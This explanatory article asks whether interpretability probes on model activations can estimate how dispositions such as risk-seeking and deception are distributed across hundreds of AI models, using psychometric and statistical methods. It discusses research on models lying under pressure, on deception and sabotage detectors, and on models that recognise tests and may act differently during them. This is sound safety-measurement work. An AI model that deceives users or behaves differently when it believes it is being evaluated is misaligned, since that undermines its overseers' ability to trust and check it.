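# Can interpretability probes measure how dispositions vary across AI models?

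## Probes, dispositions and populations of models

Large language models, which are neural networks that continue text, differ in how they tend to act as well as in what they can do. For example, they differ in whether they take gambles or give false answers under pressure. Researchers call such tendencies dispositions or propensities, and usually measure them by putting a model in many situations and recording its choices. Probes, a tool from interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), may offer a shortcut. A probe is a simple function that turns a model's internal numbers into a score for some trait.

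Suppose someone wants to know what share of 200 models is risk-seeking, or would deceive a user under pressure. A behavioural test with 50 scenarios, each repeated 20 times, takes 1,000 runs per model and 200,000 in total, and it needs more computation if every scenario is a long task. A probe needs one pass of each model over a fixed set of prompts. The tester could run the full behavioural test on a few dozen models, establish how the probe's score relates to the behaviour, and rely on the score for the rest. Whether this works depends on what the score measures. It also requires access to the models' internals, so it suits developers' own systems and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

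### From text to a score

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to each token's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and the vector at one layer and one token is an activation. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) probed Llama-3-8B for concepts such as ambition and envy. That model has 32 layers and its activations have 4,096 numbers each, so a prompt of 100 tokens yields 3,200 activations, and the researcher has to choose among them. Researchers commonly use the last token of the text, or the average over all tokens of a response, at a layer somewhere past the middle.

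A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s(x) = w·h(x) + b

Here x is the input, h(x) is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is the constant and s(x) is the probe score. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, and an activation that lies further along w has a higher score.

In a simplified example, each activation has only two numbers. On two prompts where a model took a gamble, the activations were (2, 1) and (4, 1). On two prompts where it declined, they were (0, 0) and (2, 0). The group means are (3, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference, (2, 1), can serve as w, and b = −4.5 makes the score zero halfway between the means. A new prompt with activation (2, 2) then scores 2×2 + 1×2 − 4.5 = 1.5, on the gambling side, while one with activation (1, 1) scores −1.5.

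This method is the difference of means. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies it to altruism in the model Qwen 2.5-7B, using pairs of responses that a second model rated as altruistic or not. Logistic regression instead finds the w and b that best separate the two groups by minimising the average of log(1 + e^(−y·s)), where s is the score and y is +1 for one label and −1 for the other. It converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 1.5 becomes 0.82. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which covers detecting sabotage and deception, fits one such probe at each of six layers and leaves the language model unchanged. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests both methods on deception.

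Researchers often use ridge regression when the target is a quantity rather than a yes-or-no label. It minimises the squared difference between score and target plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters when w has thousands of entries. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had a model choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, used the choices to compute how much it favoured each task, and fitted a ridge probe to those values on 4,000 tasks.

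The labels used to train a probe matter as much as the fitting. The probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) are trained on pairs in which the same factual statement follows either an honest or a dishonest instruction. The last five tokens of each statement are discarded so that the probe cannot simply pick up whether the stated fact is true. Such a probe learns which instruction the model received, and it is a further assumption that this also distinguishes a deceptive model from an honest one.

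The standard causal test of a direction is steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs and checks whether the outputs change. Ideally, the test also includes random directions of the same length, since a large enough push in any direction can disturb a model. Good classification does not guarantee an effect. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the effects of steering LLaMA-2-13B along different truth directions, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. A difference-of-means direction reached 0.77 and a logistic-regression direction from the same data reached 0.13, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews experiments in which adding a character-trait direction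 caused misaligned behaviour and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour. Such a result shows that the direction can influence one model, but it does not establish whether models that already differ in the trait also differ along that direction.

### What counts as a disposition

Philosophers usually tie a disposition to conditions. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it would do M were C to obtain. The words "fragile" and "risk-seeking" leave the circumstances unstated. A usable definition of "risk-seeking" would be "disposed to choose a gamble over a sure sum of equal expected value when a user offers both and no instruction favours either". Changing the stakes or the instructions would define a different disposition, and the 200 models may rank differently on it.

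The simple analysis has well-known counterexamples. A glass in packing material is still fragile but would not break if struck, because the packing masks the disposition. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break if struck within earshot of someone who hates the sound enough to tear the dish apart. Language models have close counterparts to both cases. A system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, can mask a model's disposition to gamble by forbidding gambling, and a request to play a reckless character can produce reckless choices in a cautious model. One defence of the simple analysis is to include the packing in the conditions. The equivalent for models is to state the system prompt along with the scenario, which is sound practice.

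A survey of 200 models also needs to measure degrees of a disposition, and the philosophers Manley and Wasserman object that a plain "would do M if C" doesn't provide them. A model's degree of risk-seeking can instead be the share of a specified set of situations in which it gambles. In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, Vetter drops the conditions and identifies a disposition by its manifestation alone, so a fragile vase is one that can break easily. Her account suits someone who asks whether a model could deceive at all, but it gives less guidance on how to compare rates.

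The values a model expresses can depend more on the prompt than on the model. *EigenBench* (2025) tests five commercial models under each of five prompted personas and scores the values of all 25 combinations, using the models to judge one another. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model 21%. This split depends on how different the chosen personas were, so it may not hold for other personas. It does suggest that some differences between models persist across prompts, and that a careless choice of prompt can obscure them.

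A disposition also differs from a capability. More of a capability helps or at least does no harm, whereas too much or too little of a disposition can cause failure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so an overly cautious model that takes the $10 and a reckless one that tries for the $500 both do worse on average than a model that tries for the $30. The researchers use easy questions so that a wrong answer reflects the model's disposition and not an inability to do the sum.

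A disposition also differs from a self-report, which is a model's own account of its tendencies in a questionnaire. Self-reports are even easier to collect than probe measurements. But Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* that some steering directions change a model's self-reported appetite for risk without changing its choices in risk tasks.

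It is also hard to infer a disposition from a single act. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be manipulating its owner's beliefs, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. Telling which requires varying the situation, for instance by making the owner visibly sceptical. A model's false statements need to be tested in the same way. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent and assured the President that a breached facility was secure. Its reply included descriptions of its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist might write them. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real.

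Their doubt also affects comparisons between models. MASK was designed to measure how often a model lies, and those rates can still be compared despite some wrong labels if the errors are equally common in every model. But Smith and colleagues found that larger and newer Google models generally rated most MASK scenarios as less plausible than smaller ones did. If models lie more readily in scenarios they take to be fictional, wrong labels will be more common for some models than for others, and a probe validated against those labels will have the same bias.

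### Three things a score may reflect

A probe labelled "risk" or "deception" may be detecting a property of the text the model is processing. Abdelwahab and colleagues measure such a property deliberately. They wrote stories in which ambition occurs only in the sentences between paragraphs, and in their published example the ambition score rises during those sentences and falls afterwards. The ambition belongs to a character, so the rise is not evidence that Llama-3-8B itself became ambitious.

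The mistake is easier to make when the score also correlates with behaviour. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B stories about earlier gains and losses that were either still open or already settled, a difference that affects how much risk people take next. They found a direction that separated the two kinds of story. Across prompts, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a wager 84 Swiss francs larger, on a scale up to 1,000. Because the stories drove both the score and the wagers, this difference shrank to 5 francs, statistically indistinguishable from zero, once Walsh and Barkett controlled for features of the prompt such as its topic and the amount at stake. Within matched pairs of stories, differences in score barely correlated with differences in wager (r = 0.07), and steering along the direction did not reliably move the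 wagers.

A common safeguard is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses one based on word frequencies, and Gilg and colleagues use a separate text-encoding model. If the text-only classifier does as well as the probe, the activations have added no information beyond what is in the text.

The score may also reflect a trait that the model attributes to someone else. A model has to represent dishonesty to judge whether another speaker is lying, and it may use some or none of the same directions for this as for its own conduct. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tests for overlap by fitting a probe while a model judges texts for deception and then applying it while the model writes deceptive text, but describes this test as not decisive. Role-play makes the distinction harder to draw. When a model speaks as a flat-earther, "false" could mean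 false according to the character or according to the default assistant. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on such answers in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* and found that many did not reliably flag what the default assistant would call false.

Some models may not distinguish their own words from other people's. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) presents the same message as the model's own, as the user's and as a system message, and compares the activations. Internal representations distinguished the model's own message in 13 of 25 open-weight models. For the other 12, a score meant to measure the model's own honesty relies on a distinction that this method did not find.

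The tester of 200 models wants to measure a tendency of the model itself, so "the model itself" needs a definition. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that to the extent a model has a self, it is the assistant character that developers shape in the later stages of training. Gilg and colleagues likewise allow that the preferences a model shows may be those of the persona it has adopted. A workable convention is to measure each model with no persona prompt and treat every persona as a separate condition. The survey results would then apply only to the 200 default assistants, and not to the same networks in other roles.

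### Ranking inputs and ranking models

Studies of probes most often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can compute it without choosing a score above which an example counts as "risky".

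That convenience is a weakness when comparing models, because adding 10 to every score from one model raises its average by 10 but leaves its AUROC unchanged. The invented figures below show two probes applied to two models. In a behavioural test, model A accepts 20% of gambles and model B accepts 70%, so a useful average probe score would be higher for B.

| Probe | Model | Scores on risky examples | Scores on cautious examples | AUROC | Average score |
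|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | 5, 6 | 1, 2 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| P | B | −1, 0 | −5, −4 | 1.0 | −2.5 |
| Q | A | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Q | B | 6, 9 | 7, 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

Probe P sorts the examples perfectly within each model but puts the two models in the wrong order. Probe Q can't sort the examples within either model, yet its average scores put the models in the right order. With only two models, that order could be luck, but the same pattern can occur with any number of models. Within-model validity and between-model validity are therefore separate properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

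Much published work concerns comparisons within a single model. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* trains a new probe for each model, so its AUROC values describe how well each probe separates honest from deceptive responses within that model. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, an earlier study of Llama-2-13b-chat, mostly checks whether a correct answer scores above an incorrect answer to the same question, which avoids the need to set a threshold. Both choices are sensible for a detector, but they remove the information a survey needs about where one model's scores lie relative to another's.

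The choice of text also matters. If a tester gives all 200 models the same prompts, differences in their averages cannot come from the wording, although they can still come from the scale of the activations or from how each model interprets the prompts. If the tester instead scores each model on its own answers, the texts differ too, and a probe that only detects reckless language will rank the models by how recklessly they write. That ranking may be correct, but the tester could have obtained it by reading the answers.

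Direct evidence of between-model validity is a correlation, across models, between a model's average probe score and how often it shows the behaviour. The models should preferably have played no part in building the probe. Running a thousand prompts on each of 20 models makes each average more precise, but the correlation still has only 20 data points. The averages must also differ between models by more than measurement error (reliability), and a given score must indicate the same level of the trait in every model (measurement invariance).

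## How probe scores could yield a distribution over models

A survey of 200 models would begin with one average probe score for each. A short equation links that score to the disposition the tester cares about:

score_i = a_g + b_g × trait_i + error_i

Here i is one language model and g is its family, a group of models that share architecture, data or a common base model. The trait is the model's true level of the disposition, such as the share of gambles it would accept across all the situations in the definition. The offset a_g is the average score of family members whose trait is zero. The slope b_g is how many points the score rises per unit of the trait. The error is everything else that raises or lowers one model's score. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) use the same form for a person's answer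 to a personality question and add that the relation need not be a straight line.

### Reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in the trait. Within one family it is

reliability = b_g² × Var(trait) / (b_g² × Var(trait) + Var(error))

With a slope of 1 and a variance of 1 for both the trait and the error, reliability is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

Adding prompts reduces only part of the error. Suppose the error variance of 1 comes from a test with 50 prompts. If all of it is due to the choice of prompts, using 200 prompts would cut it to 0.25 and raise reliability to 0.8. But some of the error may come from the model's quirks, such as an unusual way of writing numbers that raises the probe's recklessness score. If such quirks make up half of the error variance, using 200 prompts would cut the total only to 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 and raise reliability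 to just 0.62.

Testers often estimate reliability by scoring every model on two separate sets of prompts and correlating the results. With the quirks included, two sets of 50 prompts would correlate at 0.75 because each model's quirk affects both sets, even though only half of the variance comes from the trait. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between two very different ways. Two prompt sets scored by the same probe are very similar measures, so their agreement is weak evidence that the probe measures risk-seeking.

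Prompts that look interchangeable can also give different results. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites a test of whether GPT-4 could follow another person's false belief. GPT-4's accuracy on one version of the test fell from 97.5% to 0% when the story put an object on a box instead of in it. A tester who used only one wording would have missed the problem.

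### Measurement invariance

Scores are comparable across families if a_g and b_g are the same in all of them, a condition called measurement invariance. Suppose families A and B contain equally risk-seeking models, but the offset is 0 in A and 1 in B. Family B then averages one point higher and would wrongly appear more risk-seeking in a survey. Unequal slopes distort the extremes. If the slope is 1 in A and 2 in B and both offsets are 0, a model with a trait value of 1.5 scores 1.5 if it belongs to A and 3 if it belongs to B, so it exceeds a cut-off of 2 only in B.

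The formal definition, which Sühr and colleagues take from the psychometrician Meredith, is stricter. Models with the same trait level must have the same distribution of scores in every group, so the error must have the same spread too. This matters when surveying extreme models because a family with noisier scores will have more members above any high cut-off.

Metric invariance is a weaker form of invariance in which the slopes are equal but the offsets may differ. The tester can then compare two models within a family, or compare how widely two families vary, but can't compare the families' averages. Lin says metric invariance is not enough to compare the average scores of humans and language models, and adds that comparisons between several language models may need a similar check.

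There are good reasons to doubt invariance between models. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Training a model further on law can raise its overall score, but it would be absurd to say this raised its general intelligence. Training on financial text might likewise raise a model's score on a risk probe without changing how it gambles.

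A family's average score is a_g + b_g × its average trait, so scores alone cannot show whether a high average comes from the offset or the trait. Behavioural tests in each family can separate the two, because the tester can plot scores against behaviour and compare the intercepts and slopes. This works only if the behavioural test is itself comparable across families, which the MASK results of Smith and colleagues put in doubt. Aligning activation spaces can remove some differences in scale between models, but models with equal scores after alignment may still behave differently.

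### Construct validity

Even a reliable score that works the same way in every model family may measure the wrong thing. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) introduced the standard way of thinking about this problem. It defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety is an example, and risk-seeking would be one for language models.

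Their main illustration is an imaginary test X, which correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. If the only aim is to predict sweating, the correlation is enough. But if a psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, it matters that X may instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. More evidence can separate the two explanations. X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which counts against ambition.

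A probe for risk-seeking needs two kinds of evidence, which psychologists call convergent (measures that should agree do agree) and discriminant (measures of different things are not closely related). Across models, the probe's scores should rise with how often the models choose the risky option in several different tasks, perhaps casino bets, investment choices and insurance decisions. The scores should have little relation to the length of a model's answers or its tendency to lie.

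Cronbach and Meehl also show how to put rough limits on validity. Suppose a theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge, but a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity, so at most 84% is relevant. If the creativity test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity, the lower limit for the relevant share is 0.60² = 36%, though this is tentative because the task and the test could share something other than creativity. A similar range for a probe would be more informative than a statement that the probe "is valid". However, Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few psychologists quantify construct validity.

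A behavioural test is also an imperfect measure of the trait, so disagreement with it is not always evidence against the probe. Cronbach and Meehl draw a comparison with the thermometer. People first trusted it because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. It became the standard because it proved more consistent than touch and fitted better with other physical regularities, such as melting points. A probe could in principle come to be trusted over a behavioural test in the same way, but it would need a comparable record of successful predictions, and a correlation with one benchmark is not enough.

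Campbell and Fiske add that every test combines a trait with a method, and that either can produce a correlation. They propose measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Here is an invented example for two traits, with reliabilities in brackets and every correlation taken across models:

| | Risk probe | Deception probe | Gambling rate | Lying rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
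| Risk probe | (0.90) | | | |
| Deception probe | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| Gambling rate | 0.50 | 0.45 | (0.85) | |
| Lying rate | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | (0.80) |

The risk probe correlates with the gambling rate at 0.50, but the deception probe predicts gambling almost as well, at 0.45, and the two probes correlate far more strongly with each other than either does with behaviour. The probes seem to share something that comes from the method, perhaps the overall size of the activations. Campbell and Fiske's criteria require a measure to agree more with a different measure of the same trait than with measures of other traits, including those that use the same method. They also require the correlations among traits to follow a similar pattern across methods, which a tester can check only with three or more traits.

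Real data often fail these criteria. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores on a word-association test.

Psychological questionnaires given to language models have a related problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews a study in which three models took a standard personality inventory. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 points. Their answers looked consistent on the usual index of internal consistency, but they did not group into the five personality dimensions that the inventory measures in people. A probe, like a questionnaire, can therefore give consistent scores without measuring the intended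 trait.

### Latent factors in the scores of 4,395 models

There are too few published probe scores for a large analysis of this kind, but benchmarks offer a precedent. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes tracking shuffled objects and spotting sarcasm. The basic tool was a latent factor model:

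x = Lf + e

For each language model, x lists its 19 scores, f lists its levels of a few unobserved capabilities called factors, and e lists the errors. L is a table of loadings, with one loading for each pair of task and factor. Each loading is a slope, like b in the earlier equation. A statistical procedure chooses the loadings that best account for the correlations between tasks. There is convergent evidence if all the tasks that should measure a factor have high loadings on it, and discriminant evidence if the other tasks have lower loadings on it.

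Kearns fitted five factors to the raw scores. One of them accounted for 72% of the variance shared among the tasks and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. Models with more parameters also tended to score higher on it (R² = 0.47). Other researchers had called a similar factor a general ability, but Kearns argues that it mostly stands in for model size.

To test this, Kearns built a version in which model size influences the capabilities and benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Instead of one dominant factor, this version had two large ones, which explained 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and a third that explained 14%. This is evidence against a single general factor, but size may not be the reason for the split. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size produced almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. When Kearns removed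 the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

The version that included size did better on two criteria that weigh fit against complexity and slightly worse on measures of fit alone. It also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than a rival method, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

BIG-Bench Hard measures capabilities, not dispositions, and the analysis assumes invariance across families because it uses one table of loadings for all 4,395 models. The result is still a useful warning for anyone using a battery of probes, because ten probes for ten dispositions could all track model size. The survey would then produce the same ranking ten times. It is therefore sensible to include size in the analysis from the start.

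### Why the spread of scores is not the spread of the trait

Suppose a probe has passed all these checks, so it measures the right trait with an offset of 0 and a slope of 1 in every family. The remaining error still distorts the distribution, most of all at the extremes.

In an invented population, the trait and the error are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so reliability is 0.5. A tester who wants the share of models whose trait is above 2 should get 2.3%. But the two variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. A score of 2 is then only 1.41 standard deviations above the mean, and 7.9% of scores exceed it.

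Correcting each model's score separately makes the distribution across models too narrow. The best estimate of one model's trait is its score moved towards the population mean in proportion to the score's unreliability, which is called shrinkage. Here shrinkage halves every score, so a model that scores 3 gets an estimate of 1.5. This is right for a single model, because a very high score is probably due in part to luck. But the shrunken scores have a standard deviation of only 0.71, and just 0.2% of them exceed 2.

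| Quantity | Standard deviation | Share above 2 | Expected number among 200 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| True trait | 1.00 | 2.3% | about 5 |
| Raw score | 1.41 | 7.9% | about 16 |
| Shrunken score | 0.71 | 0.2% | about 0.5 |

Deconvolution estimates the trait's distribution directly from the scores. Adding independent error blurs that distribution, an operation called convolution, and deconvolution reverses the blur. When the trait and the error are both normally distributed, this takes only a subtraction. The scores have a variance of 2 and the error has a variance of 1, so the trait has a variance of 2 − 1 = 1. A normal curve with that variance puts 2.3% of models above the cut-off of 2, which matches the true share. This gives an estimate of how many models are above the cut-off, about five in 200, but doesn't identify them.

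Deconvolution assumes that the tester knows how large the error is. If the true error variance is 1 but the tester believes it is 0.5, the estimated variance of the trait becomes 1.5 and the estimated share of models above 2 becomes 5.1%. Estimating the error by comparing scores from two sets of prompts can lead to this mistake, because the comparison misses any error that a model carries across both sets. Deconvolution also assumes that the error is independent of the trait, which would be false if, for example, the probe were less precise for reckless models than for cautious ones.

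The shape of the distribution matters too. If 95% of models have a trait value of 0 and 5% have a value of 3, the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.65. A tester who knows both figures exactly but assumes a normal distribution would estimate that 0.2% of models are above 2, when the true share is 5%. The tester would then miss most of a small group of unusual models, which a safety survey might be meant to find.

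A tester can avoid assuming a shape for the distribution, but fine detail is then hard to recover. The general method, deconvolution, breaks each distribution into waves of different frequencies, where high frequencies carry fine detail such as a small separate peak. Error weakens each wave by a factor that depends on its frequency, and deconvolution divides by that factor. For normal error with standard deviation 1, the factor is e^(−u²/2) at frequency u, so the division multiplies the observed wave by 1.6 at u = 1, by 7.4 at u = 2 and by 90 at u = 3. It multiplies the random variation in a sample of 200 models by the same amounts, so the detail becomes meaningless as the frequency rises. The tester must either smooth the result, which can erase a small peak, or reduce the error before starting.

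### Correcting a count of yes-or-no cases

Some surveys measure a trait that is closer to yes-or-no, such as whether a model deceives users under specified pressure. The tester chooses a cut-off and flags every model whose average probe score is above it. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of positive results on a medical test is a bad estimate of the share of people who have the disease, and gave a correction.

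The correction uses two properties of the probe. Sensitivity is the share of deceptive models that it flags, and specificity is the share of honest models that it leaves unflagged. Let θ be the true share of deceptive models and p the apparent rate, meaning the share of all models that the probe flags. Flagged models are either deceptive models caught correctly or honest models flagged by mistake:

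p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives the corrected prevalence:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same steps to language models that grade other models' answers. The graders' true error rates are rarely known, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a calibration set of cases with known labels and accounts for the uncertainty of those estimates in the final interval.

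In a hypothetical survey, 5% of models are deceptive, and the probe catches 60% of them but wrongly flags 2% of honest models. The apparent rate is 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 4.9%. Correcting for the probe's errors gives (0.049 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02) = 5.0%, the true rate. The apparent rate is close to the true one only because missed cases and false alarms nearly cancel out.

Now the tester applies the same probe to another family, where 5% of models are also deceptive but the probe wrongly flags 6% of honest ones. The apparent rate becomes 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.95 = 8.7%. If the tester still assumes a false-positive rate of 2%, the corrected estimate is (0.087 − 0.02)/0.58 = 11.6%, which is more than twice the true rate and further from it than the uncorrected 8.7%. Measurement invariance fails here because the same cut-off gives different false-positive rates in the two families.

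An increase in the false-positive rate from 2% to 6% is hard to detect with 50 honest calibration models, because it means only about three false alarms instead of one. After one false alarm in 50, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to about 11%. Deception is rare in this example, so most models are honest, and even a small error in the false-positive rate has a large effect on the estimated share of deceptive models.

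*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction on real data, where the same difficulty arises. GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. The calibration set had no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so they had to assume that the error rates carried over to such pairs, which they describe as plausible but untested.

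The correction becomes unstable when the probe is only slightly better than chance, because sensitivity + specificity − 1 is then close to zero. If that value is 0.58, an error of one percentage point in the apparent rate becomes 1.7 points in the estimate, and if it is 0.1, the error becomes 10 points. The Bristol Vaccine Centre warns in its software documentation of another problem when the apparent rate is below the assumed false-positive rate or above the sensitivity. For example, if the invented probe flagged 1% of a family, the corrected prevalence would be negative. A tester can report zero instead, but an impossible result may mean that the assumed error rates are wrong for that family.

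### Testing behaviour in a random subset

A safer design gives up the idea that a probe validated once can replace behavioural tests elsewhere. The tester probes all N models, chooses m of them at random, and runs the full behavioural test on those. The estimate of average behaviour is

average behaviour of the m tested models + k × (average score of all N − average score of the m tested)

where k is the increase in behaviour that goes with one extra point of score. Suppose the tested models accept 46% of gambles and have an average score of 0.8, while all 200 models average 0.5, and k is 20 percentage points. The tested models were somewhat riskier than the rest, so the estimate becomes 46 + 20 × (0.5 − 0.8) = 40%. A related estimator in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) predicts the label of every case from a cheap judge's verdict, then adds the average error of those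 predictions on cases that humans have labelled.

The gain depends on r, the correlation between score and behaviour across models. The score accounts for a fraction r² of the variance in behaviour, and the tester has scores for all N models, so that fraction contributes r²/N to the variance of the estimate. The other 1 − r² is visible only in the m tested models and contributes (1 − r²)/m. Behavioural tests alone would give 1/m. Dividing the sum by 1/m gives the relative variance:

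1 − r²(1 − m/N)

With N = 200 and m = 20, the formula gives the following values, which illustrate the arithmetic and are not observed probe correlations.

| Correlation r | Relative variance | 20 tested models are worth about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.991 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 0.919 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.775 | 26 |
| 0.7 | 0.559 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 0.271 | 74 |

If probe scores correlate with behavioural test results at r = 0.7, the probe replaces behavioural tests on about 16 models, or 16,000 runs at 1,000 runs per model. At r = 0.1, it adds almost nothing. A probe whose only fault is a reliability of 0.5 would correlate at √0.5 ≈ 0.7 with a perfectly reliable behavioural test. Noise in the behavioural test would lower r further.

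The formula treats k as known, but the tester has to estimate it from the same 20 models. For normally distributed data, estimating k reduces the equivalent sample size at r = 0.7 from 36 models to about 34. At r = 0.1, the estimate becomes slightly worse than one that ignores the probe. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes PPI++, a method that chooses the weight on the proxy measure to reduce variance, so it can give a useless probe little weight.

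The same work distinguishes two ways of using calibration data. The prevalence correction can reuse one set of error rates for many language models if the rates are the same for all of them, while PPI++ needs labelled responses from the particular model under evaluation. A survey of models involves the same choice at the level of families. The random subset gives a sound estimate of the overall average even if the probe's error rates differ between families, because every family has its proper chance of being in the subset. A probe that works badly in some families only makes the estimate less precise. An estimate for one family still needs tested models from that family.

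The design is less helpful for rare traits. If 2.3% of models are above the cut-off, a random sample of 20 will include none of them 63% of the time, and the tester then has no direct evidence of how such models score. Choosing more high-scoring models for behavioural tests can help, as long as the tester sets each model's chance of selection in advance and weights the results to match.

The method depends on choosing the models at random. If the tester picks the 20 smallest models because they are cheap to run, and larger models take more gambles at the same probe score, the estimate for all 200 will be too low, no matter how strong the correlation is among the 20. The variance formula also requires independent draws, and fine-tuned copies of one base model are not independent. Choosing at random within each family and size range makes an unrepresentative sample less likely, but the results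 still apply only to the list of models the tester drew from.

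## Evaluation awareness and psychological scales: probes against behaviour across model sizes

Few studies compare an internal measure with behaviour in ten or more models, a comparison that a survey of 200 models depends on. Of two that do, one concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and its figures show no consistent link between the internal measure and behaviour. The other had models answer psychological questionnaires on behalf of real people and found a fairly strong link.

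Evaluation awareness is closer to a capability than to a disposition. A model can be better or worse at telling a test from an ordinary request, as it can at arithmetic, and this skill is separate from what the model does after recognising a test. Surveys of dispositions still need to account for it, because a model that recognises a behavioural test may act differently during it.

### A power law in model size

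Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, claimed that evaluation awareness grows with model size according to a power law. They fitted probes to models from four families (Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1) with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters. For each model they took the layer with the best AUROC and recorded how far it was from 0.5, the value for guessing. In symbols, the claim is

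|AUROC − 0.5| = c × N^k

where N is the number of parameters and c and k are constants. Every tenfold increase in size then multiplies the distance by the same factor.

A rising power law can't hold at all model sizes, because AUROC cannot exceed 1 and its distance from 0.5 therefore cannot exceed 0.5. If the distance is 0.1 at one billion parameters and 0.2 at ten billion, the law predicts 0.4 at 100 billion and an impossible 0.8 at 1,000 billion. Chaudhary and colleagues propose using the trend to forecast the behaviour of larger models, but the trend must eventually fail as models grow. They also didn't measure behaviour, so the trend describes only what a probe can detect.

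The evidence for the trend is thin. The study reports 15 models in total but names only ten across the four families, of which five are Gemma 3 models and one is GPT-OSS. The researchers left out a fifth family, Qwen 2.5, because its scores peaked in unusual layers and because other work suggested that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training. The Qwen results, reported in an appendix, did not rise with model size. Leaving them out is reasonable only if contamination explains why they didn't.

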